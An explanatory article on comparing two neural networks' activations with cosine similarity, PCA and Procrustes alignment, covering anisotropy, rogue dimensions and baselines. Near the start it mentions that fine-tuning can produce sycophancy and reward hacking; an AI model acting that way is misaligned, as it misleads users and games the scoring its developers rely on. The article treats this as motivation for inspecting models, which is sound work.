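# Comparing the internal activations of two neural networks with cosine similarity and PCA

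## Activations, model components and three senses of "the same computation"

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, whose values come from training. As it turns an input into an output, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers compare the activations of two networks to find out whether the networks do a job in the same way. They run both on the same inputs, record the activations from some part of each, and measure how similar the two records are. Two simple tools for this are cosine similarity and principal component analysis (PCA). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors (ordered lists of numbers). PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotting the vectors along the top two or three gives a rough picture of the whole set.

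Much of the demand for these comparisons comes from people who make one model from another. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) often arise at this stage. Developers therefore have reason to look at what changed inside the model before releasing it.

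Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The standard training objective penalises only differences in output, so the student may compute the teacher's answers differently, perhaps in a way that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, looked for such differences in computation between DistilGPT2, a 6-layer student with 82 million weights, and its teacher GPT2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights.

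Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest another use for comparing models in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Working out the algorithm inside a large language model can take too much computation to be practical. If a small model performs the same task in the same way, an explanation of the small model also applies to the large one.

### From text to activations

Most of the language models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token and, in GPT-2, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width.

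The result is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running sum at each token position, which every later component reads from and adds to. A component is any part that a researcher can examine on its own. The usual ones are attention heads and MLP layers (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). If x is the residual stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer does this:

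x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Since components only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore examine each term in this sum separately.

Attention heads move information between token positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. A head computes a "value" vector for every token, forms a weighted average of these vectors for each receiving position, and maps that average back to the full width of the stream. The weights come from comparing the receiving token with each source token. In models that write text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. For example, to predict "Mary" after the prompt "After Mary and John sat down to dinner, John passed the salt to", the model has to move information about Mary from the second token to the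 last, and only attention heads can do that.

An MLP layer, by contrast, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons (typically four times the vector's width), applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back to the original width. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at each position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

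For a given prompt, each component adds one vector at each token position, and stacking these vectors as rows gives a matrix of tokens by dimensions. In GPT2, whose width is 768, a 20-token prompt gives a 20 × 768 matrix for each component. The model has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so a single prompt gives 156 such matrices. Each head first computes a weighted average with only 64 numbers and then maps it to 768 numbers, so an author has to state which of the two vectors the comparison uses.

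With many prompts, a researcher can stack the activations for all tokens into one matrix, keep a single row per prompt (often the last token's), or average over prompts at each position. Averaging gives mean token activations, which PCA plots in this literature usually show.

### Matching the two models' inputs

An activation depends on both the input and the weights, so a difference between two models' activations means little unless both models received the same text. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two matrices, produced from the same inputs in the same order, and returns one number. Row 7 of one matrix has to belong to the same token as row 7 of the other. If the rows slipped by one, so that the activation for "Mary" in one model was matched with the activation for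 "and" in the other, even two identical copies of GPT2 would look different.

GPT2 and DistilGPT2 share a tokenizer, so the rows of their activation matrices match automatically for the same prompt. Models from different families often use different tokenizers. One may keep "unhappiness" whole while another splits it into three tokens, which gives the matrices different numbers of rows. The usual solution is to compare words or whole prompts instead of tokens, by keeping only the last token's vector for each word, averaging the vectors within a word, or using one vector for the whole prompt. All of these discard some information about individual tokens, so the comparison is coarser than one between models that share a tokenizer.

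Networks of different depths are also hard to compare, because no rule determines which of GPT2's twelve layers corresponds to layer 3 of DistilGPT2. A researcher can match layers by relative depth, or compare every layer with every other and report the full table. Reporting only the best-scoring pair is risky, because some pair will score best even if no layers correspond. To match attention heads, Haskins and Adams first worked out what each important head does on the task, then paired heads that do the same thing.

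Width matters because a dot product, and therefore cosine similarity, needs two vectors with the same number of dimensions. Klabunde and colleagues list several measures with this requirement and suggest preprocessing the activations, for instance by padding the shorter vectors with zeros or reducing both sets to the same number of dimensions. Another option is to train a separate encoder for each model that maps its activations into a common space, as in the crosscoder that Barez and colleagues describe. Measures such as representational similarity analysis first compare activations within each model, so they never need a dot product between the two models. Equal width is not enough to make a direct comparison meaningful, because the seventh number in one model's vectors may not represent the same thing as the seventh number in the other's.

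### Same behaviour, same representation, same algorithm

If the inputs match and the two matrices are very similar, what the researcher has learned depends on which of three claims is in question. Ordinary computer programs show the differences between these claims more clearly than networks do.

Bubble sort and selection sort are two programs that sort lists of numbers. Bubble sort goes through the list, swapping neighbours whenever the left one is larger, and repeats until nothing needs swapping. Selection sort finds the smallest number, swaps it into first place, and then does the same with the rest of the list.

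The two programs have the same input-output behaviour, meaning that they return the same sorted list for any list they are given. One can prove this for programs this short, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, as the mathematician Noson Yanofsky notes in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*. With language models, researchers can only check that the models agree on a finite set of test prompts.

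How much two models appear to agree also depends on the measure. A common one is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A difference of x means the model gives the correct token e^x times the probability of the wrong one. On prompts that count upwards (1, 2, 3, 4), where the wrong token is the last number in the prompt, Haskins and Adams report average logit differences of 6.12 for GPT2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2. These correspond to odds of about 450 to 1 and 43 to 1. Both models clearly favour the correct number, so a test that only checks which of the two tokens is more probable would show no difference between them. The logit difference shows that DistilGPT2, the student, favours the correct number much less strongly.

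The programs have the same representation if, as they run, they hold the same information in memory in the same arrangement. Here is the list after each swap.

| Input | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2), then (1, 2, 3) | (1, 3, 2), then (1, 2, 3) |
| (2, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 3), then (1, 2, 3) | (1, 3, 2), then (1, 2, 3) |

Someone who tested only the first input would find identical memory contents at every step and might conclude that the two programs are the same, even though they differ on the second input. Any claim that activations match has the same weakness, because it covers only the inputs the researcher tested.

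Conversely, the same steps can produce very different activations. A bubble sort could store the negative of every number, swap neighbours when the left one is smaller, and flip the signs back at the end. It would go through the same steps as ordinary bubble sort and hold the same information at each one, yet the cosine similarity between the two memories would be −1 throughout, the lowest possible value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its hidden layer stores the inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees, and the output step undoes the rotation, so the answers match those of an unrotated network. Whether the two hidden layers count as the same representation depends on which changes of coordinates one ignores.

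*Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams's essay in The Transmitter on comparing brains and AI models, distinguishes the information a system contains from how that information is arranged. If a regression can predict one system's activity from another's, the second system contains the information needed for the prediction. Geometric measures test whether the two systems arrange it similarly. The standard tool for finding information inside a single model is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls something a representation only if its content can be decoded reliably and changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected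 way.

Claiming that two systems run the same algorithm adds a claim about use. They must go through the same intermediate steps and use the results in the same way. Suppose a selection sort begins by finding and storing the largest number but never uses it again. A probe would easily find that number in memory, but showing that it plays no part in the sorting requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, and measures how much behaviour changes. Ablating the stored maximum would leave the list correctly sorted, but ablating the position of the smallest number would break the sort, because the program uses that position for its next swap.

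Sun and Toneva built transformers to behave alike while using different algorithms. The task is to decide whether a sequence of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Of their six hand-coded solutions, four sort the sequence and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They generated 100 networks from each solution, with differing architectures and weights. All 600 reach at least 96% accuracy, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a network sorts or counts.

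"Same algorithm" is nonetheless the least well defined of these claims. Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, places algorithms between programs and functions. Two programmers' versions of mergesort are different programs for one algorithm, while mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms for one function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise general rule exists for deciding when two programs share an algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor. To find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 42, one version takes remainders. Dividing 42 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. The other version subtracts repeatedly, going from 42 to 30, 18 and 6, and then from 12 to 6. These could be counted as two algorithms or as one algorithm with division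 spelled out, and the difference disappears on a very simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction.

The sorting programs raise the same question. *Causal Abstraction* writes out bubble sort with every comparison as a separate variable, then drops the comparisons and keeps only the list after each pass, and finally keeps only the unsorted input and the sorted output. At that last level, bubble sort and selection sort are the same. This seems only to restate the problem, but it does mean a claim that two networks share an algorithm is incomplete until its author names the steps that have to match.

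Work on whether separately trained models converge draws a similar distinction. Barez and colleagues use "weak universality" for convergence on the same algorithms, even if the representations differ, and "strong universality" for convergence on the representations themselves. They find weak universality better supported, because attention patterns and circuits recur across models. Support for strong universality comes mostly from similarity scores, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only the algorithm recurs, a description of its steps may transfer from one model to another, but a particular direction in one model's activations will have to be found again in the other.

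## Cosine similarity between two models' token activations

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v, with d entries each, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of u. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. High values can make the vectors seem more closely aligned than they are. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, and 0.9 to about 26 degrees.

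Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so (1, 2) and (100, 200) have a cosine of 1. Length matters in a transformer because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a student model and its teacher have residual streams of similar length, and a head in the student writes in the same direction as a head in the teacher but with a tenth of the length. The cosine is 1, but the student's head changes its stream far less. Authors who report a cosine should therefore also report the ratio of the lengths.

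### Four quantities with one name

Two components produce a pair of vectors for each token, so their "cosine similarity" depends on how an author reduces these pairs to one number.

One way to summarize the cosines across tokens is to average them. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, with copies fine-tuned on four different tasks. Chopra took the cosine between each token's activations before and after fine-tuning, averaged the cosines over the tokens in each prompt, and then averaged the results over the test prompts. The final average was at least 0.96 for all four tasks at all three layers examined.

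Another way is to average the activations over several tokens and then compute a single cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averaged the activations of the last eight tokens of each prompt to compare four base models with reasoning models distilled from them. The cosines per prompt were between 0.79 and 0.96. Averaging removes variation between tokens, so two models can have a high cosine even if their activations on individual tokens differ.

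Some authors instead compare differences between means. They subtract a model's mean activation on one kind of prompt from its mean activation on another, which gives one direction per model. This has the advantage of cancelling anything the two kinds of prompt have in common. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between such directions for harmful behaviour, for every pair of models in a fine-tuned set.

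The remaining way is to flatten. For attention heads, Haskins and Adams lay each head's mean token activations end to end as one long vector, and take the cosine of the two long vectors. (For MLP layers Haskins and Adams compare principal directions, so their MLP scores are not cosines between activations at all.) If a_t and b_t are the two models' vectors for token t, the flattened cosine is

Σ ‖a_t‖ ‖b_t‖ cos(a_t, b_t) / √(Σ ‖a_t‖² · Σ ‖b_t‖²)

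with each sum running over the tokens. Tokens with long vectors therefore count for more. Take a 20-token prompt in which the first token's vector has length 100 in both models and a cosine of 1, while the other 19 vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0. The average token cosine is 0.05. The flattened cosine is 0.998.

### A two-token example

Even when these measures agree, they can all fail to detect an important difference between the models. Suppose model A gives tokens 1 and 2 the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and model B gives them (10, −1) and (10, 1). For token 1, the dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and both vectors have length √101, so the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The cosine for token 2 is the same. Both models have the mean vector (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model A, and (0, −1) and (0, 1) in model B.

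| Quantity | Raw activations | After subtracting each model's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the token cosines | 0.98 | −1 |
| Cosine of the two mean vectors | 1 | undefined, since both means are now zero |
| Cosine of the flattened matrices | 0.98 | −1 |

Tokens 1 and 2 differ only in the sign of the second entry, which is reversed between the two models. This reversal barely lowers the raw cosines because the constant 10 is much larger than the second entry. Model A's vector for token 1 has a cosine of exactly 1 with model B's vector for token 2, so the wrong pairing of tokens scores higher than the right one.

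The −1 also needs care, because flipping the sign of model B's second dimension would make the two models' vectors identical, as with the bubble sort that stored negated numbers. And with only two tokens, subtracting the mean always leaves two exactly opposite vectors in each model. Centred cosines need many more tokens to be informative.

### Anisotropy

Like those in the example, real activations often have a large part that hardly changes from token to token and a small part that varies. Researchers call this anisotropy. Since a 2019 paper by Kawin Ethayarajh, they have usually measured it as the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen tokens in one model. If activations spread evenly in all directions, this average would be near 0.

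*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two checks to run before trusting a cosine similarity. The first is the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs of inputs. The second is the length of the mean activation divided by the mean length of the activations. This ratio is near 1 when all the activations share a direction and near 0 when they cancel out. If all the activations have the same length, the average cosine of independently drawn pairs equals the square of this ratio. In the two-token example, the ratio is 10/√101, or about 0.995.

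Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found anisotropy in models that read characters or bytes and in every speech model they tested, where the average cosine was at least 0.2 at every layer. To find a cause, they added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer and found that attention concentrated on fewer tokens as the added vector grew. They also found that the vectors that determine attention in a BERT model drifted along shared directions during training as attention sharpened. They conclude that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention, which seems a little strong, since two of their vision transformers showed little or none of it. Most of the vision models they tested that use convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, also lacked it.

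This can happen without attention, though. The Mamba language model architecture replaces attention with a running state, updated at each token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) compared a small Mamba model's states after the last token of each sentence and found a mean cosine of 0.9999 over 1,000 sampled pairs of sentences. In the entries they printed, the states for "The cat sat on the mat" and a sentence on quantum entanglement matched to about three decimal places. Comparing such states with another model's would give almost the same number whatever the sentences were.

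Cosine similarity depends on both the choice of vector and the text. When Wagh and Singh averaged the same model's token outputs instead of taking its final state, ten unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of only 0.453, but a standard set of 1,500 sentence pairs gave 0.9966. Those pairs are often close in meaning, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all. A baseline measured on one set of texts evidently can't be used for another.

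The measurements above each concern a single model, but anisotropy also affects comparisons between two models. Each activation is the sum of its model's mean activation and a remainder specific to the token. If the means are much longer than the remainders, the cosine between the two models' activations is close to the cosine between their means for every token. When one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the means usually point in similar directions, so every cosine is high even if the remainders differ. When the models come from separate training runs, the means may point in unrelated directions, and every cosine is then near zero even if the remainders match perfectly.

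Anisotropy is not clearly a defect in the models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) surveys work that treats it as a form of dimension reduction that may help models generalise. It causes problems when people interpret a raw cosine as if unrelated inputs would score 0.

### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a handful of dimensions can produce most of the anisotropy. Their method follows from the formula. Since the dot product is a sum over dimensions, the cosine is too, and dimension i contributes

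u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging each dimension's contribution to the cosine over many random pairs of tokens shows how much of the average cosine comes from that dimension. Researchers did this for four transformers of width 768, using 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia. In the eleventh layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, the average cosine was 0.981, and one dimension contributed 99.6% of it. In GPT-2's last layer, three dimensions contributed 97%. The researchers called such dimensions "rogue". The rogue dimension in XLNet's last layer had a mean value of 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08.

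A dimension with a large constant value would push every cosine up without changing which pairs score higher. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top dimensions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. In XLNet's last layer, after they removed one dimension, the cosines over the other 767 explained less than 3% of the variation in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% of the variation after they removed one dimension and 23% after they removed three. In these layers, cosine similarity in effect measured one to five dimensions.

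It would be reasonable for a few dimensions to dominate cosine similarity if the models relied on those same dimensions. To test this, the study set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Other researchers have found outlier dimensions in BERT whose removal does hurt the model, so one should not assume that rogue dimensions are always unimportant to the model.

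In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested cosine similarity on nineteen text encoders of up to seven billion weights. In GPT-2, the extreme case, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had a mean cosine of 0.996. Variance was concentrated in this way in nine of the encoders. On the other ten, cosine agreed with human labels of sentence similarity as well as any of the eighteen alternatives tested. On the nine, comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values raised the correlation with the labels by an average of 0.053, from a low baseline of 0.324.

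Most of the ten well-behaved encoders were explicitly trained using cosine similarity. The internal activations of ordinary language models are probably less well behaved. The degree of anisotropy also varies widely between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that, among the token embeddings of six large modern models, those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. No fixed threshold, such as "above 0.9 means similar", could work for all six.

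Cosine can still be useful despite these problems. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) used it to search 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words, with activations from a speech model that has strong rogue dimensions. Each word appeared in ten recordings. At the best layer, 55% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 17% for a standard acoustic baseline. One of the ten recordings was always the source of the query, which made the task a little easier, but the gap is still large. Ranking the recordings by cosine was informative even where the absolute values were nearly equal.

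### Why first tokens need separate treatment

The most extreme activations tend to occur at particular tokens, especially the first. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the average cosine similarity between tokens in first position was above 0.99 in most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

More recent models have the same peculiarity on a larger scale. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few entries in the residual stream of Llama and Qwen models often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. These "massive activations" appear only in the intermediate layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, from which the residual stream carries them forward, and finds that they look much the same for every input. The trigger may be a single entry in the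 input to one MLP layer. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the huge values appear once that entry passes a certain size.

These enormous entries in the first token's vector occur together with the attention sink, a pattern in which later tokens direct much of their attention to the first token although it has little relevance to them. The usual explanation is that the rescaling step before attention turns a vector with a few enormous entries into a nearly constant one, which gives the attention heads a fixed target. *OrthoRank* (2025) shows that in Llama models the first token's vector hardly changes from one layer to the next after the sink has formed, while the vectors of other tokens keep changing.

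In a left-to-right model, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. If every prompt starts with the same token, this activation is identical across prompts, and averaging over prompts doesn't shrink it. Tokens at later positions differ between prompts, so much of their activation averages out. The first token therefore stands out even more in mean activations than in a single prompt.

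Because the first token's vector is so long, it can almost alone determine a flattened cosine between two models, as in the 20-token example. In an average of the 20 token cosines, the first token has only one-twentieth of the weight, so a real disagreement there is easy to overlook. Haskins and Adams found such a disagreement between GPT2 and DistilGPT2 because they looked at the first token on its own. It is sensible to report its cosine and length separately, and to do the same for any other token with an unusually long vector.

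### What chance alone produces

If two vectors point in random directions, their cosine will be close to zero but not exactly zero. Rotating the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis changes no angles. If the second vector is then scaled to length 1, the cosine is its first entry. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Each entry is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

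For d = 768, the standard deviation is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations, about 0.108, as its threshold for significance. At 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.0156. *GYROval* (2026) uses this baseline to compare the directions that represent two cultural value scales across three models of that width, a Qwen3 model and two Russian fine-tuned ones. Five of the six cosines lie within two standard deviations of zero. The sixth, between the two Russian models, is 0.296, about 19 standard deviations above zero. This similarity could come from a shared representation of the value scale or from what the two models inherited from their base.

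The chance level is therefore useful for ruling out a similarity but far too lenient for establishing one. *Axis Tour* (2024) gives conditions under which the 1/√d rule holds: the entries are independent with a mean of zero, and no single dimension dominates the dot product. Anisotropic activations violate the zero-mean condition, and rogue dimensions dominate the dot product. Subtracting the mean only partly fixes this. If most of the variance lies in k dimensions, and both models use the same ones, the standard deviation of chance cosines is roughly 1/√k. Parupudi estimates that GPT-2's sentence vectors effectively use about two dimensions, which would put that standard deviation near 0.7.

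A better baseline is the average cosine similarity between model A's activation for each token and model B's activation for a different token. The test is how far matched pairs exceed this baseline, and the two-token example would fail it. A permutation test can turn the difference into a significance level. If matched tokens average 0.98 and mismatched ones 0.97, only the difference of 0.01 is specific to the tokens.

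Tsatsos applied a similar idea to directions. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts turned by 31 to 35 degrees between a base model and its distilled version. In the smallest model, which has 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between the two directions was 0.82, about 49 standard deviations above the level for random directions. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt begins with "How", and these turned by similar amounts. The high cosine is therefore evidence that distillation left most directions roughly in place, not that it preserved the harmfulness direction in particular.

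### Centring, standardising and removing directions

Centring subtracts each model's mean activation from all of that model's activations. This removes the constant part that causes most anisotropy, and it revealed the difference in the two-token example. However, it also removes any constant difference between the models. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, the centred activations would be identical before and after, even if that vector changed the model's behaviour on every prompt. Subtracting one shared mean from both models would preserve that difference. The mean also depends on the prompts, so an author has to state which prompts were used to compute it.

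Centring removes a dimension's mean but not its variation, so it fails when a rogue dimension varies a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by checking whether they made cosines between words agree better with people's similarity ratings. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still largely determined the cosine.

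Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary equally. It was the most successful correction in their tests, with gains nearly everywhere except in BERT's early layers. However, it discards the relative importance of the dimensions, so one that carries only slight noise counts as much as one that carries most of the signal. A dimension that never varies, such as the first one in the two-token example, has to be dropped because its standard deviation is zero.

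Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations puts the two models' vectors in slightly different units. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, though this choice changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers used. Without any scaling, the cosines for one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts went into the calculation, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated. Centring alone would not have helped, because the vectors being compared were differences of means, in which any constant offset had already cancelled.

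A third correction subtracts the mean and then removes the directions along which the activations vary most. Mu and Viswanath proposed it for word vectors and suggested removing about d/100 directions, where d is the activation width, so about seven when d is 768. Removing these directions may also remove real information. When Parupudi removed the top ten from the nine concentrated encoders, the correlation between cosine and the human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely changed it. On the ten other encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014. The result also depends on how many directions one removes, and in GPT-2's last layer Timkey and van Schijndel found no number that helped much.

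Both studies evaluated corrections by how well one model's cosines matched human opinions about words or sentences. A correction that does well on that test may not be the best for comparing two models. Reporting both the raw and corrected values at least shows how much the result depends on the correction.

Chopra's study suggests how much difference a high raw cosine can miss. Chopra compared both the raw activations and the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. After fine-tuning on a reasoning task, the cosine between the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22 was 0.960 for the raw activations and 0.557 for the feature lists. The raw activations were not centred, so anisotropy probably accounts for some of the higher figure. The lower figure may also be misleading, because the autoencoder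 learned its features from the original model and may describe the fine-tuned model's activations badly.

Standardising and comparing ranks both work dimension by dimension, so they depend on dimension i meaning the same thing in the two models. Rotating one model's coordinates is enough to break that correspondence.

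## Shared and unshared coordinates, and how to align two models

Two models have shared coordinates if each dimension means the same thing in both. Nothing in training ensures this for networks that start from different random weights, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and each training run ends with a different set.

### Changes that leave the output the same

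The simplest such change is a permutation. Swapping neurons 7 and 8 of an MLP layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the layer's output. GPT-2's MLP layers have 3,072 neurons each, and any order gives the same output. The heads within an attention layer can be reordered in the same way.

The residual stream also allows rotations. Components read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so one can rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. The matrices that write to the stream apply the rotation, and those that read from it undo it, so each component works with the same numbers as before. In many recent models, the rescaling step divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation doesn't change, but then multiplies each dimension by a learned number. One has to move those learned numbers into the next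 weight matrix before rotating the stream.

MLP neurons don't have this freedom. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons before it gives a different result from mixing them afterwards.

In a simple example, model A has width two and scores each token by the dot product of its activation with the output weights (1, 2). Model B is model A with its activations and output weights rotated by 90 degrees, so each activation (x, y) becomes (−y, x) and the output weights become (−2, 1).

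| Token | Model A | Model B | Cosine | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Rotating a two-dimensional activation (x, y) by 90 degrees gives (−y, x), and the cosine between the two is always 0 because their dot product is −xy + xy. Rotating the dimensions in pairs gives the same result at any even width. Two separately trained networks could therefore have a cosine near 0 either because they are unrelated or because they are the same network in different coordinates.

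### Coordinates inherited from a common starting point

A fine-tuned copy starts with the original model's weights, so the two models initially have identical coordinates. Fine-tuning is usually short and changes the weights little, so cosine similarity between their activations is often meaningful without aligning them first.

A distilled student may also inherit its teacher's coordinates, depending on how its developers set its initial weights. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a student with the same width as its teacher, the language model BERT, but half as many layers. The developers initialised the student with about every second layer of BERT, which *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) lists as layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. Starting from random weights instead lowered the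 student's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by 3.69 points from 77.0, more than removing any one term of the training objective did.

One of those terms rewarded a high cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's hidden states. Because training raised this similarity, a high cosine between DistilBERT's and BERT's hidden states is weak evidence that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

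Neither Hugging Face's model card, *DistilGPT2*, nor the notes that accompany the training code, *Distil*, state whether DistilGPT2 began with layers from GPT-2, or which ones. The model card describes the training procedure as similar to DistilBERT's, and the notes describe applying "the same method" to GPT-2. The notes also recommend initialising a student from a few of its teacher's layers, but the example they give is BERT. DistilGPT2 probably did begin with layers from GPT-2, but a study that depends on shared coordinates should check.

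This is easy to check because both models' weights are public. One can compute the cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same token and compare it with the similarity between their embeddings of different tokens. If matching tokens score much higher across the vocabulary, the models share coordinates at least at the input.

Another option is to use a student whose starting weights are known. Li and colleagues built a six-layer student by copying layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of GPT-2, then trained it without a teacher on half of a public web corpus. It predicted Wikipedia text about as well as DistilGPT2, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 45.19 against 45.26. Training took 35 hours on eight processors, compared with 768 hours for DistilGPT2.

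### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

If two models don't share coordinates, one can look for the rotation that brings their activations closest together. Let A and B be the two models' activation matrices, with one row per token and the same number of columns, after subtracting each model's mean. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the matrix R that minimises

‖AR − B‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of AR and B. R has to be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all lengths and angles. That allows rotations and reflections but no stretching.

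Expanding the square gives

‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is ‖A‖² and not ‖AR‖² because R preserves lengths. Only the last term depends on R, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible.

The matrix M = AᵀB is the cross-covariance of the two models, up to a constant factor. Its entry in row i and column j is large if dimension i of model A and dimension j of model B tend to rise and fall together. Singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on that are never negative. Substituting this and reordering the product inside the trace gives

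tr(RᵀM) = tr(ZΣ) = σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + …, with Z = VᵀRᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of Z is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving for R gives

R = UVᵀ

For the four tokens in the table, both means are already zero. The products of model A's dimension 1 and model B's dimension 2 add up to 9 + 9 = 18, and the products of model A's dimension 2 and model B's dimension 1 add up to −1 − 1 = −2. The other two entries of M are zero. In the decomposition, U is the identity, the singular values are 18 and 2, and Vᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R therefore equals Vᵀ and takes (3, 0) to (0, 3) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). This is the 90-degree turn, and after it is applied, every token cosine is 1.

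A good fit alone does not show that the models are alike, because a rotation in many dimensions has many free parameters (294,528 at width 768). If 100 tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another in each model, some rotation maps the first set exactly onto the second, however the tokens are paired. Random vectors of width 768 nearly meet this condition, so fitting a rotation to 100 tokens of noise would give an average cosine above 0.9.

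The remedy is to fit the alignment on one set of prompts and measure the match on another. The means should also come from the first set. Splitting by prompt is better than splitting by token, because tokens in the same prompt share much of their context and a random split of tokens would put near-duplicates in both sets.

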